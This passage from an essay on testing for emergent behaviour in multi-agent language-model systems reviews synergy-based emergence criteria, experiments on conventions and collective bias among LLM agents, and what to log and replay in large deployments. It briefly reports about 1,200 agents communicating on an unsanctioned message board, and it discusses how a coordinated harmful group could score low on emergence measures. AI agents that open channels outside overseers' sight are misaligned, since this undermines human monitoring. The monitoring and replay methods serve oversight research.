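The larger models win more often and generally show more evidence of emergence, but Gemini, which has the highest success rates, has an unremarkable pooled p-value. Some Qwen3 agents reasoned in circles when 8 was too low and 9 was too high, without concluding that the other agents' guesses had changed. Riedl therefore gave the Qwen3 agents an extra instruction to repeat their last guess if they caught themselves reconsidering more than once. This instruction could have made their guesses more predictable.

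### Should emergence require synergy about outcomes?

In October 2026, Riedl and Rosas proposed a general standard under which an AI system's behaviour is emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to its task. They want to replace loose talk of wholes exceeding their parts with a claim that data could refute. The standard is clearly better than inferring emergence whenever a team beats a single agent, since the team might win just because one member is good.

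This criterion is also easy to satisfy. Suppose two agents work on separate halves of a project and never communicate. Each succeeds half the time, and the project succeeds only if both do. This is the earlier case of two coins that must both be 1, which has 0.31 bits of synergy by the definition that Riedl and Rosas work through. If the outcome is instead the number of halves completed, the synergy rises to 1 bit, although the agents do nothing differently. In this example, emergence depends on how researchers score performance, although Riedl and Rosas say that their notion of it, unlike "emergent abilities", does not.

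Their reporting guidelines deal with part of the problem by calling for evidence that interaction produced the synergy, and that shared cues, autocorrelation and estimation bias did not. For the two strangers, if an analyst paired agents from different projects and recalculated the outcomes, the synergy would be just as high, which would show that it didn't come from interaction. But this changes the standard from having synergy to having more synergy than unrelated agents would.

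Their caution about positive Ψ scores does not hold for every V. They warn that if Ψ is positive and the parts' contributions are close to zero, the score "reflects the macro, not synergy". This is sensible for a V such as air temperature, which the parts do not determine. But in the persistent parity system the parts contribute exactly zero and all the information is synergistic, so an analyst who followed the caution literally would reject the clearest example in the theory.

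The requirement can also exclude behaviour that is clearly collective. If every agent adopts the same convention, you can predict what the group will do from any one of them, so the agents provide redundant information about the group.

### Conventions in populations of language models

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) describes how conventions form among LLM agents. In each encounter, two randomly chosen agents each pick a letter from a list of ten. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they do not. Each agent remembers only its last five encounters, and the prompt describes a game with one partner, not a population. Populations of 24 agents nevertheless settled on a single letter, and with three of the four models they did so by the fifteenth round.

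All the agents in a population used the same model, so they might agree because they already shared a preference. This happened when the list contained the whole alphabet, where single agents strongly preferred A and every population chose A. With the list of ten letters, however, different runs of the same model could settle on different letters. A shared preference cannot explain why agents agree with others in their own run but not with those in another run.

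An established convention resembles the earlier system of identical bits. If half the runs settle on Q and half on M, and V is the letter in use, Ψ across the runs is 1 − 24 = −23 bits, and correcting for redundancy raises it only to zero. The convention is therefore not emergent by Riedl and Rosas's standard, though the process that led to it might be.

Flint Ashery and colleagues call a convention emergent if it arises from local interactions without a central authority. In a later paper, they add that experiments that report the state of the whole group to its members cannot, strictly speaking, test for this. Riedl's main example is a game that reports the group's total after every round, so their definition would exclude it. Riedl's definition would also exclude their main example.

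The strongest evidence of influence comes from interventions. After a population had settled on one letter, Flint Ashery and colleagues planted agents that always used another. A large enough group of these agents converted everyone else. With Llama 3, as few as 2% of the population (one agent in a population of 48) could overturn a weak convention, whereas overturning a strong convention with Llama 2 took 67%. These experiments show that agents change their behaviour in response to others, which a value of Ψ cannot establish.

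Populations also favoured some letters even when single agents had no preference before the game began. In tests of Llama 3.1 with only Q and M, agents without memory chose M 50.8% of the time, but by their third encounter they chose it 56.3% of the time. The preference arose because agents treated mirror-image histories differently. After one pair of failed encounters they chose M 85% of the time, but after the same history with the letters exchanged they chose Q only 45% of the time.

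This bias can be predicted from the behaviour of individual agents if they are tested with memories of past encounters. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, recorded how likely a model was to choose each of two words after every possible history. An agent that remembers up to five encounters can have 1,365 different histories, including the shorter ones at the start. They then used these probabilities to simulate populations without calling the model again, and the results closely matched those of real agents. For large populations, equations for the whole group predict the outcome. The bias is therefore not strongly emergent, and where the equations work, it is not weakly emergent in Bedau's sense either.

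Group size also matters. Flint and colleagues found that interaction between agents could create, strengthen or reverse a preference. For one pair of words, single Llama agents preferred "straight", but populations of six or more tended towards "gay". The outcome became certain above a threshold group size, which ranged from two to about 10,000 agents depending on the model and the words. The result of a test on a small group may therefore not hold for a large deployment.

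A further objection is that the agents may simply be reproducing published research from their training data. Barrie and Törnberg (2025) make this argument in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*. They gave the prompt to 14 models and asked what it resembled. Most identified a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the best move. Many also predicted that the players would converge.

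*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) points out that, from each model's perspective, it was playing a single partner. If every agent kept to its first successful letter, different pairs would get stuck on different letters and the population would never agree. Memorised research also does not explain why planted agents can overturn a convention. These are good arguments against the claim that the agents follow a script, but they do not show that the agents would have found their individual strategies without the training data. The data leakage objection is stronger against claims that language models reveal how human societies form conventions.

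### What to log in a large deployment

A company running hundreds or thousands of agents cannot control conditions as tightly as in these experiments, so most of the work of testing comes before calculating a score.

| What to log | Why |
|---|---|
| Every action and message, with its time | To reconstruct the trajectory |
| Everything each agent reads, including shared files | To distinguish influence from coincidence |
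| Model version, prompts and sampling settings | To identify common drivers |
| Instructions from people | To separate their decisions from the agents' |
| When each agent starts, stops or loses its memory | To handle changing membership |
| Saved copies of each agent's state and tools | To replay the episode |

Logs of what agents read are especially important because agents may communicate through channels that nobody planned. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the incident.

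Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, shows how hard it is to recover missing information later. People could prompt their agents to post, or post in an agent's name. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to detect this from the timing of posts, since the agents' software wakes them at regular intervals. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their mean. Among agents with enough posts, Li classed the roughly 15% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 55% that scored above 1 as influenced by people.

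Evidence from a 44-hour shutdown supported the method. People had to reconnect their agents afterwards, and 88% of the agents that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 37% overall. But an agent that wakes on schedule and posts on a random half of those occasions scores 0.71, so Li's threshold would not class it as autonomous even if no person intervened. With a log of human instructions, researchers would not have to infer human involvement from timing.

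### Choosing macro variables and handling turnover

The analyst should choose the macro variables before looking at the results and calculate them only from logged states. For agents that do office work, candidates include the number of unfinished tasks, the share of agents working on the same problem, and how concentrated messages are among a few senders. For social platforms, *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) suggests others, such as the shapes of discussion threads and how attention to posts changes over time. At least one candidate should measure something other than task success, since agents may coordinate on things nobody asked them to do.

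A stable average across agents' posts is weak evidence of coordination. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, represented each Moltbook post as a list of numbers that captures its meaning. The daily average soon almost stopped changing, while individual posts remained very different and agents barely adapted to each other. Independent writers would produce the same pattern. If pairs of posts have an average similarity of only 0.1, on a scale where 1 means identical, the averages of 10,000 independently written posts on each of two days will have a similarity of 0.999.

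In large groups, redundancy will usually make Ψ negative. The analyst could treat teams as the parts, or use the complete correction by Sas and colleagues, which compares V with the best single agent. Either choice changes the question, so the report should state which one the analyst made.

Agents also join and leave. On Moltbook, about three-quarters of the agents that Li first classed as autonomous later disappeared from the data. Turnover alone can make a macro variable predictable. Suppose every agent has a fixed habit, and each hour a random 1% of them are replaced by agents with randomly chosen habits. The average habit then has a correlation of 0.99 from one hour to the next, although no agent changes its behaviour or reads a message. An analyst can avoid this by following only the agents present throughout a chosen period, but should then check whether they differ from those that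 left.

### Replaying an episode without communication

Agents that share a base model, a prompt or a news feed may act alike without any contact. Shifting their records in time does not control for such common drivers. Unlike a flock, however, software agents can start again from a saved state. The analyst should replay the same episode many times under three conditions, with copies of the tools that cannot affect anything outside the test:

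| Replay | What changes | Interpretation if the score stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Only the random choices | This is the expected variation between runs |
| Communication removed | Agents cannot read each other's messages or shared files | Common drivers, averaging or turnover can account for the score |
| Messages exchanged | Agents read messages from a different run of the same episode | The score does not depend on agents responding to each other |

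Swapping messages is a useful addition to removing them, because removal also gives the agents less to read, which could change their behaviour for reasons unrelated to coordination. The analyst should recalculate V in every replay and keep inputs from outside the group the same. Running some agents on a different base model is another useful check, since behaviour that depends on a shared model should then weaken.

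If the score falls only when communication is removed or altered, that is good evidence that the agents affect each other, but not that they share a goal or are dangerous. Agents that answer each other's questions while pursuing unrelated tasks could produce the same result. A dangerous group can also have a low score. If 1,200 agents all carried out the same harmful plan, each one's actions would reveal what the group was going to do, and this redundancy would make Ψ strongly negative. To find out whether agents share a goal, an investigator should read their messages and observe whether they find another route to the same outcome when one is blocked. To assess the danger, the investigator also needs to know what that outcome is and what the agents have the access and ability to do.
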